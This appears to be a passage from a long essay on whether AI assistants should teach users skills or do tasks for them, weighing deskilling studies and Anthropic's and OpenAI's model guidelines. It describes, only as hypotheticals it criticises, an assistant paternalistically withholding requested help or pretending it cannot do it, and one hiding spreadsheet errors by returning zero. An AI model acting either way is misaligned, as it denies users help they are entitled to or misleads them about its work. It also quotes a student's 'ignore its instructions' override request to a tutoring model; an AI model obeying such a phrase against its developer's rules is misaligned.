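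The partnership does not end, which is no problem for Maimonides because the poor man's share of the profits replaces the alms. But the analyst and the assistant may divide the work the same way every month, and she may never learn what the dollar signs do. She no longer asks for a favour, but she still can't do the job alone. The incentives also differ, because a human partner gains when the business does well, while the company that sells the assistant may gain simply because she keeps coming back.

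She already has a job, and the task in the fourth answer gives her practice rather than wages, so it is closer to the apprenticeships that Epstein praised. The second and fourth answers both add teaching to Maimonides' list.

The four forms therefore do not show that Maimonides would have preferred skill-building help. The better argument for it is that understanding why the reference moved helps the analyst with future formulas, not just the one that needed repair.

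### When the analyst lacks time

A giver can hand over money in a moment, and a poor man can spend it on whatever he lacks, but the analyst has to acquire an ability by her own effort. Skill-building help therefore takes time, which she may be short of. If she already knows about dollar signs but has overlooked them and must send the report in an hour, the formula is a better answer than a hint. Maimonides' rule that the giver must supply what the person lacks would also favour the formula. Even *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024), which warns against technology that serves only people's short-term wants, does not suggest that every user should want an assistant for self-improvement.

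The objection shows that an assistant should not always teach. It is weaker against the argument from mentoring, since the mentor in the story solves the first problems and speaks up only when a pattern appears. An assistant could fix the formula now, add a sentence about what went wrong, and leave the practice for when the user has more time.

The quieter day may not come, though. If every report is urgent, the analyst will have a good reason to take the finished formula each time and may never learn to write one. This would be never-skilling, failing to acquire a skill because the AI did the work that would have taught it. Ferdman's argument applies well here, because the analyst's workload would be more to blame than any decision she made. She may also be short of time partly because she lacks the skill.

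An assistant that can't tell whether a user lacks time or skill could ask her. Asking causes a small delay, and Sturgeon and colleagues note that experienced users may prefer an immediate answer based on a guess.

Ability also has an advantage over money because nobody can seize it, as a creditor could seize a farmer's oxen. The analyst may still lose hers through disuse. Understanding the formula also helps her check the assistant's work. Suppose the assistant had changed the formula to show zero whenever it couldn't find a price. The errors would disappear, but the sales total would be too low, and she would be more likely to notice if she understood the formula.

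## The case for doing the task

The analyst wanted a sales report, and the formula was only a step towards it. Many users likewise want a letter or a translation and have no plans to become good at producing one. Defenders of substitution start from this point and add that people have always left work to others, that some people cannot do the work themselves, and that lessons take time a person may need for learning something else.

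### The result is usually what a person needs

Suppose a tenant gets an eviction notice with the wrong date on it and has ten days to object. An assistant that writes a sound objection may keep him in his home. A course in housing law would prepare him for another such notice, which he probably won't get. The letter could count as the highest level of help, like a gift that ends the need to ask. It would also help him before he loses his home, and an objection costs much less than rehousing a family.

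The argument is strongest for tasks that come up once or twice in a lifetime, such as writing a will or applying for a visa. It is weaker for work that comes back every week, such as answering suppliers' emails, because a shopkeeper who has an assistant write one reply will soon have another to write.

People also ask for things that are only part of what they need. If the tenant's objection leads to a hearing, he may have to explain it himself, and a letter he doesn't understand won't help him much. A job applicant has the same problem if an assistant fills her cover letter with claims she can't back up in the interview. Doing the task well in these cases includes telling the person enough to use the result, which usually takes only a few sentences.

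### Bakers and calculators

One argument for doing the task is that an AI assistant is another specialist, like a baker, and that people who hand over one skill will build others. Someone who buys bread is not usually thought worse off for it, since the baker is better at baking and the customer has time to get good at something else. The poor man whom Maimonides wanted to see in work would presumably have spent some of his wages on bread too.

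Researchers have tested a version of this claim with calculators. Ellington (2000), in *Effects of hand-held calculators on precollege students in mathematics classes*, pooled 53 studies. Pupils did better at both calculation and problem solving when they could use a calculator in the test. The tests without calculators matter more here because they measure unaided performance. In those tests, problem solving improved in every grade. Pencil-and-paper work improved among pupils of low ability and average pupils in high school, while calculators made no difference to it for other pupils. Ellington had too little data to tell whether the gains lasted or carried over to new kinds of problem.

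Margondai, Rader and colleagues (*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, 2026) cite two meta-analyses of calculator use, covering 79 and 54 classroom studies, that also found improved skills. They count this as evidence against the fear that tools for thinking make people worse at thinking.

But Ellington's results come from classes that added calculators to traditional teaching, so pupils were still learning arithmetic, and the results do not show what happens when calculators replace that teaching. According to the Education Endowment Foundation's *What maths teachers need to know about pupils using calculators*, which summarises a research review for teachers in England, calculators help provided that pupils also learn mental methods. A pupil who wants 4271.3 × 289.6 should first work out that the answer is near 4000 × 300, or 1.2 million. If the display then shows about 123,000, the pupil knows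 they mistyped something. The Research School Network's *From soundbite to sound practice* quotes the same review's conclusion that pupils who learn this way tend to use calculators less, but better.

Many adults do not check like this. LaCour, Cantú and Davis (2019), in *When calculators lie*, gave 120 American students an on-screen calculator that added 15% to the right answer on two of six problems. For 1,994 minus 1,942, it showed 60 instead of 52. Of the students who used the calculator for that problem, 21% repeated the calculation or corrected the answer. On a harder division problem, only 7% did. Students with better number skills were more likely to notice. In a later experiment, the researchers offered a reward for good performance, which made students more accurate overall but no more suspicious of the calculator.

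If calculators moved skill from doing sums to checking them, people lost much of it in the process. The comparison with the baker also fails here, because a customer can tell that bread is stale without knowing how to bake, but spotting a wrong sum takes some of the same skill as getting it right.

### Memory aids and satellite navigation

In experiments, reminders can cut memory errors to a tenth or less, according to *Metacognitive training facilitates optimal cognitive offloading*. Studies of everyday life have also found strong improvements.

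The results are less encouraging when an expected reminder fails to appear. Dupre and Ball (2026), in *Let it go*, asked 320 students to watch for certain words, such as DUNE, while doing another task, and to type the word paired with each, such as MANOR. In the second of two sessions, students who expected reminders and got them responded correctly 76% of the time, compared with 24% for students who had none. The researchers promised another group reminders but withheld them. That group averaged 15%, compared with 29% for students in the same part of the study who had never expected reminders.

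This is a drawback of relying on the aid, but it is not deskilling. The students who felt sure of a reminder reported thinking less about the word pairs while they waited, which is sensible if the reminder is coming. Nothing in the experiment suggests that their memories got worse. Relying on reminders is a good trade for most people with a working phone.

Satellite navigation is a harder case for defenders of substitution. *GPS use and navigation ability* (Miola, Muffato and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 23 studies and found that GPS use had weak negative correlations with people's knowledge of their surroundings (−0.18) and their self-rated sense of direction (−0.25). The link with success at finding the way was close to zero and very uncertain, and the researchers judged 69% of the studies to have a moderate or high risk of bias.

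Part of the link may exist because people who already get lost easily have more reason to buy the device. In *GPS navigation assistance is associated with driving mobility in older drivers*, Morrissey, Jeffs and colleagues (2025) surveyed 895 drivers aged 65 or over. Those who rated their own sense of direction lower used satellite navigation more often, but frequent users did no worse on tests of orientation and memory.

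The largest but least specific body of evidence comes from *A meta-analysis of technology use and cognitive aging* (Benge and Scullin, 2025), which combined 57 studies of 411,430 older adults and found that the odds of cognitive impairment were 58% lower among those who used digital technology. The link held after adjustment for health, education and income. But the studies were observational, so they cannot rule out that some people stopped using computers because their memory was failing. Learning to use a computer at seventy is also mental exercise, so the finding is a poor test of what happens when people hand their thinking to a machine.

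The older tools give some support to the claim that skill moves elsewhere, especially where someone kept teaching the skill.

### People who cannot do the task

A man with a severe tremor asks an assistant to fill in a benefits form. He knows the answers but cannot write them down, so teaching him to fill in the form instead would amount to refusing to help him. Other people could learn but shouldn't have to, such as a woman who must tell six companies that her husband has died.

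London and Heidari (2023), in *Beneficent Intelligence*, set out what it means for an AI system to assist someone. They borrow a model from the economist Amartya Sen, in which what a person manages to do and be, *b*, depends on three things:

*b* = *f*(*x*; *s*, *c*)

Here *x* is the person's resources, *s* the conditions of the society they live in, *c* their own characteristics, and *f* how they choose to use their resources. A two-storey house, for example, is safe shelter for someone with strong legs, but becomes less safe as their legs weaken. London and Heidari treat an AI system as a resource, so an assistant that fills in the form adds to *x*. A lesson is mostly meant to change *c*. For the man with the tremor, *c* is not going to change, so help has to come through *x*, or through *s* if someone can persuade the benefits office to take answers by telephone.

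London and Heidari also hold that help must do more than make up for something a person lacks. It must advance plans that matter to that person, and help that ignores those plans can become unjustified paternalism. They do not discuss lessons, but their standard applies to lessons too. A helper who presses a course in filling out forms on a man who wants his benefits is replacing the man's plan with a different one.

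Doing a task for people can help them a great deal, even when the tool is simpler than an AI assistant. In Morrissey and colleagues' survey, drivers who used satellite navigation covered about 6,900 miles a year, compared with about 5,500 for those who didn't. Users also drove more than non-users among people who were poor at finding their way. Driving matters a great deal to independence in old age. However, the difference in mileage may arise because people who drive a lot have more use for the device.

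Stroke patients are a clearer case, because the illness takes the ability away. *Compensatory Strategies to Improve Functional Cognition Post-Stroke*, a review for caregivers, reports that about 41% of survivors have trouble remembering to do things they had planned. Diaries, phones and pagers have all helped, but the review also recommends that patients learn to tie a task to a habit, as in "when I brush my teeth in the morning, then I will take my medications". A patient may well want both a pager and the habit. An assistant would also be wrong to assume that no disabled user can learn.

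Neither the satellite navigation nor the pagers involved an AI assistant, which can do far more for a disabled person but can also go wrong in more ways. A pager that fails is silent, whereas an assistant might list a symptom the man does not have on his benefits form, and he may not notice if his eyesight is also poor.

### Time to learn something else

If the analyst spends an hour learning lookup formulas, she can't use that hour to find out how her company sets its prices, which might do more for her career. Whether a skill is worth the time depends on the skill, but the argument here is about who decides what she learns. An assistant that turns each request into a lesson decides for her, and she ends up studying whatever she happened to get stuck on.

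The strength of this argument depends partly on how much work an assistant saves people by doing their tasks, and the best figures come from programming. Cui, Demirer and colleagues (2025) combined three randomised trials with 4,867 developers in total and found that developers with an AI tool that suggested code completed 26% more tasks. Newer tools write whole programs, and the gains look larger.

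*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company whose technology chief had told them in June 2025 to double their output with AI. The study measured output in pull requests, which are batches of proposed changes to the shared code. Developers averaged 21 a month in early 2025 and 44 in April 2026, and the share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise. The company did not assign the tools at random, so the researchers are cautious about how much of the increase to credit to AI. Their main estimate is that AI multiplied each developer's output by about 1.5. They also regard the company, which put no limit on spending for these tools, as close to a best case.

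The developers do not seem to have spent the time they saved on learning. They worked about one more day a month, and the share of their activity outside normal hours rose from 7% to 11%. He and colleagues did not measure learning, and developers whose company demands twice the output will tend to use saved time to produce more. Still, the argument from time assumes that users keep the hours the assistant saves, and an employer may take them.

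More code also doesn't necessarily mean more useful software. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) used data on more than 100,000 developers to compare those who adopted AI tools with similar developers from a year earlier. Developers with the full range of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work unattended, recorded 180% more changes to code, but they worked on only 50% more projects and released only 30% more finished versions. Four large app marketplaces gained new apps, but people's total use of new apps in their first three months did not increase.

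Demirer and colleagues attribute the gap to the work that people still have to do, such as reviewing changes and preparing a release. They estimate the elasticity of substitution between AI output and human effort, which measures how easily one can replace the other, at 0.25. Because this is below 1, more AI-written code can raise output only up to a limit set by how much of the remaining work people complete. If the elasticity were 1 or more, enough AI-written code could make up for any shortage of human work.

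That is awkward for the first argument, since a developer can receive a lot of finished code and still not have the result, which is software that somebody uses. It fits the fourth argument better. If reviewing code and choosing what to build are the bottlenecks, a programmer might do well to let the AI write routine code and spend the time saved improving those two skills.

It isn't clear, though, that a person can learn to review code without having written much. Researchers also disagree about who gains from the tools. Cui and colleagues found larger gains for less experienced developers. A later study of about 160,000 programmers, described in Utrecht University's *Productivity of AI use in software coding not equal among users*, found that beginners used AI the most but experienced programmers got the gains. If the later study is right, learning to program is still useful for someone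 who plans to leave most of the programming to a machine.

### When the assistant also decides

The main reply is that a calculator performs one operation, while a general assistant can also take over the judgement about when that operation is needed. A shop owner using a calculator to work out whether a discount would pay still has to decide what to multiply, allow for the extra customers a lower price might bring, and judge whether the answer is plausible. If she asks an assistant instead, it can choose the calculation, do it and tell her what to conclude.

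Margondai and colleagues make a similar point about writing and reasoning. Earlier tools stored information and did calculations but left people to compose their own thoughts, whereas generative AI can compose for them. The researchers call this a hypothesis with early and limited support, and say it is still an open question whether AI will break the pattern of earlier tools.

The judgement seems fragile even with simple tools. *Get the unbalance right* summarises research finding that people tend to hand over more than they need to, and more still if they were allowed to before. Knowledge seems to protect them. *Google effects on memory* (Gong and Yang, 2024), a meta-analysis of relying on internet search instead of remembering, found that people who knew more were less affected, much as the students with better number skills were quicker to doubt the calculator. Substitution is therefore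 safer for people who already have some of the skill than for beginners.

At the company that He and colleagues studied, AI tools took on judging code as well as writing it. By April 2026 they had written about 90% of the pull requests. The share that at least one person reviewed had fallen from 89% to 68%, while the share that an AI reviewed had risen from about 19% to 84%. When people did review a change, they approved it without comment more often than before. The rate of reversals stayed steady, which is evidence that this did no sudden harm. But somebody has to notice a fault before anyone reverses the change, and people were reviewing a smaller share of the changes.

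Defenders of doing the task can answer that people handed over judgement long before AI. Clients let lawyers decide which statute to rely on, and patients let doctors choose the blood test. Maimonides let givers leave the choice of recipients to a charity fund, but only while its managers deserved their trust. To follow that advice, a giver had to know enough about the fund to tell when something was wrong.

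## The case for letting the user decide

A man with a tremor who needs a benefits form filled in and a teenager who has to pass an algebra exam need different help from an AI assistant. On a third view of what assistants should do, the right help is sometimes skill-building and sometimes substitution, depending on what the person wants and would still want after thinking it over.

Maimonides' rule that a giver must supply what the poor person lacks supports part of this view, because it makes the right gift depend on the recipient, who may lack a coat or a horse. But what a person lacks may differ from what he wants, and Maimonides did not leave the decision to the recipient. He told givers to trick a needy man who refused charity, and he condemned a sick man who was too proud to take it. The rule supports fitting help to the person more than it supports letting the person choose it.

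### What developers tell their models

Companies that build assistants have to choose some default between teaching and doing the task, since a model will respond even when the user has stated no preference. Several companies now publish the instructions they give their models.

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes the values and behaviour that Anthropic tries to train into its Claude models. It accepts the forms of reliance "that a person would endorse on reflection". Its example is similar to the analyst with the broken spreadsheet. A person who asks for code may not want to learn how to write it, so Claude should provide the code unless the person has expressed a wish to improve or Claude can reasonably infer that depending on it is bad for them. The document illustrates the second exception with a person who relies on Claude for emotional support,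 which gives little guidance on when relying on Claude for code would become harmful.

Askell and colleagues also list what Claude should attend to in any request. For the analyst, the list would include the formula she asked for, the correct report she needs it for, her unstated expectation that the rest of the sheet will stay as it was, her right to have the job done her way, and her long-term wellbeing. Everything except wellbeing favours just giving her the formula, and they want Claude to care about wellbeing "without being paternalistic or dishonest".

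In one of their smaller examples, Claude is fixing one bug and notices another. It should point out the second bug but need not fix it. This fits the compromise of repairing her formula and adding a sentence about what went wrong.

The *Model Spec* (2025) from OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, ranks instructions in five levels of authority, from highest to lowest: fixed rules, OpenAI's own adjustable rules, the instructions of developers who build products on its models, users' requests, and guidelines that context alone can override. To explain why models need defaults, OpenAI asks whether an assistant should give "a detailed, explanatory response or simply deliver runnable code", but it doesn't answer the question there. It prefers to put as many instructions as possible at the lowest level, partly to "avoid being paternalistic", so a hint in the conversation or the user's history can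 be enough to change how the model responds.

OpenAI does lean slightly towards growth. Its models should assume, unless there is evidence otherwise, that users have a "weak preference towards self-actualization". A model might therefore add an explanation to the code, but the assumption would not justify withholding the code, because OpenAI does not let it override what a user has asked for.

Anthropic and OpenAI both want a model to raise its doubts when a request seems to work against the user, and then to respect the user's decision. The main difference is that Anthropic offers a test for telling good reliance from bad, while these OpenAI rules mostly determine who decides.

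OpenAI treats emotional reliance more strictly. According to its *Model Release Notes*, the October 2025 version added a section at the top level of authority that discourages language likely to make users isolated or emotionally reliant on the assistant. Developers and users can't switch that section off, but anyone can change how much a model explains. OpenAI revised the document again in December 2025 and August 2026. Its summaries of those revisions deal mainly with teenagers, false premises and how models describe their own limits, and mention no change to the choice between explaining a task and doing it.

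In September 2026, Microsoft opened a public consultation on its own draft, the *Humanist AI Code of Conduct*. *Microsoft sets out humanist AI code* (Gibson, 2026) reports that the draft applies to the company's in-house models. *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (Revell, 2026) reports that the 37-page draft focuses on keeping people in control of superintelligence. Microsoft intends it to guide development from 2027. This kind of control is separate from learning, since the analyst could have complete control over an assistant that writes all her formulas and still be unable to write one.

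These documents describe the companies' aims. Askell and colleagues warn that Claude may not always live up to the constitution, and OpenAI admits that its released models do not yet fully follow the *Model Spec*.

### When the user is not the one who decides

One of OpenAI's examples shows a limit on the user's choice. A developer instructs a model to tutor a ninth-grade student in algebra by giving hints but not solutions. The student gets a problem about the dimensions of a rectangular garden and tells the model to ignore its instructions and solve it step by step, instead of trying it first.

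OpenAI wants the model to suggest solving the problem together and to ask how the student would turn the description into an equation. If the model instead wrote *w*(*w* + 3) = 40, with *w* as the width, and worked out that the garden is 5 metres by 8, it would break the developer's rule, which outranks the student's request.

Askell and colleagues would probably reach the same conclusion. They compare a company that builds a product on Claude to an employer, whose reasonable instructions a new employee would follow without needing to know the reasons.

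So under both sets of rules, the decision may belong to whoever set up the assistant, such as a school. This seems right for a fourteen-year-old who would rather be doing something else. It is less comfortable at work, where an employer could use the same power to have an assistant give answers without explanations, to save reading time. The analyst might then get only answers even if she wanted to learn.

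OpenAI gives developers this latitude partly because it expects those who restrict users too much to lose them to competitors. With tutors, this competition could do harm, because a student who is tired of hints can switch to an app that gives the answer, even though the first app may be the better tutor.

### Working out which help a person wants

If nobody has set a rule, the assistant has to work out what the person wants. It can infer this from the request, the setting, the person's earlier requests, or the answer to a direct question, but any of these can mislead it.

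An explicit request is the best evidence of what a user wants, but many people paste something in without making one. OpenAI suggests that a user who pastes only an error message is hoping for an explanation, and that one who pastes code along with failed tests is hoping for a fix. That is a reasonable guess, although the first user may well want a fix too. Even an explicit request can be ambiguous. A student who asks for a solution "step by step" may want to follow the reasoning, or may need working to copy out because the teacher gives marks for it.

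The learning tests in HumanAgencyBench, by Sturgeon and colleagues, cover only users who ask to be guided without being given the answer. A model could score ten out of ten on all of them and still be poor at noticing when someone wants to learn but hasn't said so.

Context can suggest what a user wants, but it can also mislead. A problem about the dimensions of a garden looks like homework, and a message that mentions a three o'clock meeting looks like work. But a teacher preparing an answer sheet may type in the same garden problem as a student, and so may a parent checking the student's work. Askell and colleagues tell Claude to avoid "unfounded assumptions about a user's age based on indirect or inconclusive information". An assistant that gave hints to everyone with a school problem would be making that kind of assumption, and would annoy many teachers who wanted the answer.

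A user's earlier requests might show a pattern that a single request can't. If the analyst has asked for a lookup formula every Monday for two months, she evidently hasn't learned to write one, but she may not want to, just as someone who buys bread every day may not want to bake. The pattern is a reason to ask her whether she wants to learn, but only weak evidence of what she will say.

The assistant may also see only part of the pattern. ChatGPT shortens very long conversations to the newest and most relevant parts, and the analyst may use one assistant at work and another at home. If she shares an account with a colleague, the assistant could conclude that one person keeps forgetting what she learned last week, when in fact two people are each asking for the first time.

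The remaining option is to ask the analyst whether she wants the formula or wants to learn how it works. Askell and colleagues recommend asking when a request is genuinely ambiguous, and OpenAI warns against trivial questions. A question takes only a few seconds, but if it comes with every request, people will stop reading it. OpenAI similarly notes that an assistant that keeps seeking permission for small actions may train the user to approve everything. The analyst would soon click "just the formula" out of habit, even when she had time to learn.

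When the assistant can't tell whether a user wants to learn or wants the task done, it should consider which mistake is easier to undo. If the analyst gets a hint when she wanted a formula, she loses a minute and asks again. But a student who wanted to work out the width of the garden can no longer do so once she has read that it is 5 metres. The assistant therefore has good reason to hold back the answer when a task looks like an exercise, at least until it has asked what the user wants. For most other requests, giving the answer spoils nothing, and Anthropic's default of providing the code makes sense.

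### Sorting tasks in advance

Users can remove much of this guesswork by deciding beforehand which tasks they want to do themselves. Daniel Miessler, who writes technical tutorials and essays, divides tasks into "Job" and "Gym" in *Keep the Robots Out of the Gym* (2025). A labourer lifts a heavy box because somebody needs it moved, so a machine might as well lift it. A person at the gym lifts a weight for the sake of lifting it, so using a machine to lift it would defeat the purpose. Miessler advises people to be careful about accepting AI help with Gym tasks.

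The division depends on the person. If a novelist and a plumber both asked an assistant to improve a paragraph, only the novelist would be skipping practice. Miessler counts critical thinking, problem solving and building arguments as gym work because they are central to how he sees himself. Readers can start by asking who they want to be in a world where AI does most things better than they do, then list the skills that person needs and sort them.

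Miessler has not kept AI out of the gym entirely, and expects to keep using it for some gym tasks because it makes the work go further. To compensate, the assistant reviews that week's gym work with Miessler in a weekly session and asks questions about it, such as how the assistant produced the code and why it chose a particular design. This is one person's routine, and Miessler hasn't measured whether it works. Explaining a finished design is also probably easier than coming up with one, so someone could do well in these sessions while getting worse at designing things unaided.

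Some tasks belong in both groups. A newly qualified nurse working out the rate for a drip needs practice at the calculation, and the patient needs the right rate now. If there is time, she can do the calculation herself and then have the assistant check it.

Beginners have a harder time, because they have to sort their skills before they know which ones they will need. The analyst may file lookup formulas under "Job" at twenty-three, then at thirty be responsible for other people's spreadsheets and unable to tell which are wrong. People need to revisit any such list, perhaps whenever their work changes.

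Still, a standing instruction is better evidence of what a user wants than a request made in a hurry. If the analyst has told her assistant that she wants to learn formulas except on report days, it can offer a hint on other days without guessing at her deeper wishes, because she has already decided.

### When a choice goes against a person's own values

Most users will never write such a list, and what they choose in the moment may differ from what they would endorse later. London and Heidari describe this gap by distinguishing a person's considered values, *v*, from her other preferences, *u*. Her considered values are well informed and express her idea of a good life. Her other preferences include any strong desire she acts on without considering what it means for those values.

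It hardly matters if she follows *u* in a trivial choice, such as which pencil to sign a form with. When the choice is major and *u* conflicts with *v*, London and Heidari call following *u* a breakdown in agency.

Asking for a spreadsheet formula is much closer to choosing a pencil. But if the analyst makes the same choice two hundred times over three years, she may end up without a skill she would have wanted on reflection. That loss may be momentous even though no single choice was. An assistant that checks her requests one at a time for a breakdown in agency won't find one.

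London and Heidari's model does not solve this problem, because it covers only the time of the interaction and treats a person's skills and other characteristics as fixed. They acknowledge that people acquire skills such as reading by repeating an activity, and that the choice of time span is itself an ethical question. It may be the most important ethical question for an assistant, because the lesson may help the user more over a career even though the finished formula helps more over an hour.

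### Why overriding the choice is paternalistic

London and Heidari do not assume that a person can add up all her goals on a single scale. Their account therefore makes it harder to justify an assistant's insisting on a lesson, even if the assistant knew the analyst's considered values and those values favoured one.

In their model, *v* gives each way of living a list of scores, one for each of the person's goals. One option, *b*, counts as better than another, *b*′, only if

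*v*(*b*) ≻ *v*(*b*′)

which means that *b* does at least as well on every goal and better on at least one. Say the analyst has two goals, to become good at her job and to have her evenings free, and give her options some invented scores out of ten.

| Help she receives | Skill at work | Free evenings |
|---|---|---|
| Formula alone | 2 | 8 |
| Formula with one sentence of explanation | 3 | 8 |
| Half-hour lesson | 6 | 5 |

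The formula with a one-sentence explanation is better than the formula alone, assuming the sentence takes no noticeable time to read. But neither the explained formula nor the lesson is better overall, since each serves a different one of her goals better. Her values therefore rule out only the bare formula, and the choice between the other two is hers. An assistant that forced the lesson on her could not justify it by saying she would endorse it on reflection, because she might reasonably choose either after reflecting.

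Real lives don't have scores like these. London and Heidari warn against such crude ratings and do not intend anyone to program their model into a machine. The argument depends only on the weaker claim that people have goals they cannot trade off exactly, which seems true of almost everyone.

London and Heidari think that AI systems can wrong the people they deal with in five ways: unjustified paternalism, coercion, deception, exploitation and domination. An assistant too eager to teach would be paternalistic if it refused to give the analyst a formula until she finished an exercise. If it pretended that it couldn't write the formula, it would also be deceiving her. Maimonides allowed givers to deceive a proud man so that he would take help he needed, but the assistant's deception would keep help from someone who had asked for it.

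London and Heidari accept some concern for a person's good. They hold that people are entitled to certain basic capabilities, listed by the philosopher Martha Nussbaum, and that an interaction is wrong if it leaves someone unable to live above a minimum level of those capabilities. But being able to live that way doesn't oblige anyone to do so. Someone who is free to take time off may prefer to work long hours because she finds the work fulfilling, and respect for her plans counts against forcing her to rest.

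By the same reasoning, an assistant should leave the analyst able to learn, by explaining whenever she asks, but should not make her learn. Her entitlement to a basic minimum does not require anyone to preserve her skill with lookup formulas. But Nussbaum's list includes practical reason, so an assistant has a stronger case for pushing back if someone hands it every decision in their life, which was Ferdman's worry. The argument also does not apply to the student who demands the answer to the garden problem, because London and Heidari limit their model to adults competent to decide for themselves.

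An assistant should normally give adults the result they ask for, and it may suggest something else but not insist. Considering what a person "would endorse on reflection" is still useful for deciding what to suggest. It would be dangerous to use that test to overrule people, because the assistant has to guess what they would conclude, and a company that gains from heavy use has a stake in the answer.

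Asking the real person later would be safer. After a month, the assistant could show the analyst the eleven formulas it has written for her and ask whether she is happy with this or would like to start writing them herself. She would be away from the deadline and able to see the whole pattern, as she was not when she made the requests. But London and Heidari count a person's values as considered only if they are well informed, and she cannot give an informed answer unless she knows how a year of finished formulas would affect her ability to write one alone.

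## Whether having the task done weakens skill

None of the main studies follows people for a year while an assistant writes their formulas. The experiments with AI assistants last from a few minutes to a school term, and the hospital studies compare periods of several months. The studies also concern two different losses. One is never-skilling, or failing to learn a skill in the first place, which is the risk for the analyst who never understood why her table reference moved. The other is deskilling, or losing a skill through disuse, which is the risk for a manager who wrote such formulas for ten years and now asks an assistant for them.

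Researchers can look for never-skilling by comparing people who learned something with AI to people who learned it without. Deskilling is harder to study because researchers have to test people who already have a skill, wait while they use AI, and then test them again without it.

### Students practising mathematics

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised trial that compared two kinds of AI help with none. Nearly a thousand students at a high school in Turkey took part in autumn 2023. An earlier version of the paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, describes the design. In each of four 90-minute sessions, a teacher went over a topic, the students practised, and then they took an exam without books or laptops. Every exam problem closely resembled one of the practice problems.

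Some classes practised with only their notes and textbook. Others also had a chatbot running OpenAI's GPT-4, which would give students the answer if asked. The remaining classes had a guided tutor running the same model. Its prompt contained the correct solution, the mistakes teachers expected, and an instruction to give hints without revealing the answer.

Students without AI averaged 28 marks out of 100 in practice. The chatbot raised that by 14 marks (48%) and the tutor by 36 marks (127%). On the exam, students without AI averaged 32 marks. Those who had practised with the chatbot scored 5.4 marks (17%) lower, and those who had practised with the tutor scored 0.4 marks lower, a difference that chance could easily produce.

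The 17% drop sounds bigger than it is because everyone's marks were low. Cohen's *d*, the difference between two group averages divided by the spread of the scores, is easier to compare across studies. Researchers usually call 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. The chatbot's effect on the exam was about 0.2, and the true loss could plausibly be anywhere from 1 to 10 marks. The tutor's result is more precise, and a loss of more than about 3 marks is unlikely. But the tutor did not improve exam marks, even though it more than doubled practice marks.

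The chatbot was also right only 51% of the time when Bastani and colleagues asked it for the answer to each practice problem ten times. So it might have harmed students by teaching them bad methods, rather than by sparing them the work. Because the practice and exam problems were paired, the researchers could check whether students lost most on exam problems that resembled the ones the chatbot got wrong. Its reasoning errors cut practice marks sharply but made no clear difference on the exam, though its arithmetic errors may have done a little harm there. The researchers concluded that students had mainly used the chatbot as a crutch. Newer models make far fewer mistakes in school mathematics, which makes it more tempting to rely on them.

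The tutor differed from the chatbot both in having the answers and in withholding them, so the trial can't show that withholding answers was enough to prevent the loss, although the check on errors makes that the more likely explanation. The exam also came straight after the practice, so we don't know how the students would have done a week later. However, the practice and the exam both counted towards students' grades, which gave them a reason to try that volunteers in online experiments often lack.

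### Developers learning a new tool

The analyst's situation is closer to that of the 52 programmers in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026). Shen did the research on a fellowship at Anthropic, where Tamkin works. Anthropic sells AI coding tools, so it had no obvious interest in finding this result.

The programmers had to use Trio, a library of ready-made Python code for running several operations at once. None of them had used it before. They had up to 35 minutes for two tasks, such as writing a timer that printed every second while other functions ran. All of them had instructions and web search, and half also had an AI assistant that could write the complete solution. Afterwards, they took a 27-point quiz on Trio without AI.

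The programmers with AI scored an average of 4.15 points lower out of 27. Shen and Tamkin call this a 17% difference, although it is closer to 15%. Cohen's *d* was 0.738, well above the figure for the Turkish students. The AI did not save a significant amount of time on average. The time limit may hide some of the saving, because four of the 26 people without AI ran out of time on the second task, while everyone with AI finished it.

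The researchers then watched recordings of the programmers' screens and sorted the AI users by how they had worked.

| How the programmer used the AI | People | Average quiz score | Average minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left all the coding to it | 4 | 39% | 19.5 |
| Asked a question or two, then left the coding to it | 4 | 35% | 22 |
| Had it check and fix the code again and again | 4 | 24% | 31 |
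| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors alone | 7 | 65% | 22 |
| Asked for code together with an explanation | 3 | 68% | 24 |
| Had it write the code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 86% | 24 |

All six people in the first and last rows let the AI write the code, but the two who then asked questions scored more than twice as high as the four who did not. Asking took less than five extra minutes. If the pattern held up, having the AI do a task and then asking it a few good questions could teach as well as doing the work oneself.

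But two people are far too few to establish that. The programmers also chose how to use the AI, and those curious enough to ask how the code works might have learned more anyway. To find out whether the questions themselves help, researchers would have to randomly assign people to ask them.

The trial has other weaknesses. The programmers received a flat fee, were told to finish as fast as they could, and had no reason to expect to need Trio again. A programmer whose job depended on Trio might read the generated code more carefully, or go back to it the next day. The quiz also tested only whether the programmers understood the concepts and could read code and find faults in it, not whether they could write it.

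Shen and Tamkin had trouble keeping the comparison group from using AI. In their first pilot, 35% of that group used it, and after stricter warnings about 25% still did. The researchers switched to another recruitment service and used screen recordings to check for AI use. Other online experiments that only ask people not to use AI may have the same problem.

### Ten minutes of help with fractions

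Participants in the Trio experiment didn't have the skill to begin with, so they couldn't lose it. Liu and colleagues instead tested adults on things most of them had learned at school. In three randomised experiments with 1,222 people in total, participants solved a series of problems with or without an AI assistant. The researchers then took the assistant away without warning and gave everyone the same three problems to solve alone.

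The assistant ran on GPT-5 and already had each problem and its solution, so a participant could type "answer?" and copy the reply. Pay did not depend on correct answers, and anyone could skip a problem. The researchers treated skipping as a sign that people had stopped trying.

| Experiment | People analysed | Solved, after using AI | Solved, no AI | Skipped, after using AI | Skipped, no AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
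| Fractions | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, repeated | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading comprehension | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first experiment has a serious flaw. Liu and colleagues wanted to leave out people who could not do fractions at all, so they removed anyone who solved fewer than three of the twelve practice problems. But people with the assistant could pass by copying its answers. This filter and a simple attention check removed 43 of the 163 people working alone and only 6 of the 191 with AI, so the group without AI lost its weakest members while the AI group kept most of its own.

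If the researchers had removed the same share of the AI group, they would have removed about 44 more people. If all 44 had scored zero on the final problems, removing them would have raised the group's average from 57% to about 75% and closed the gap. This is the extreme case, since some of the 44 would probably have solved something, but a filter like this can create much of a gap even if the AI has no effect.

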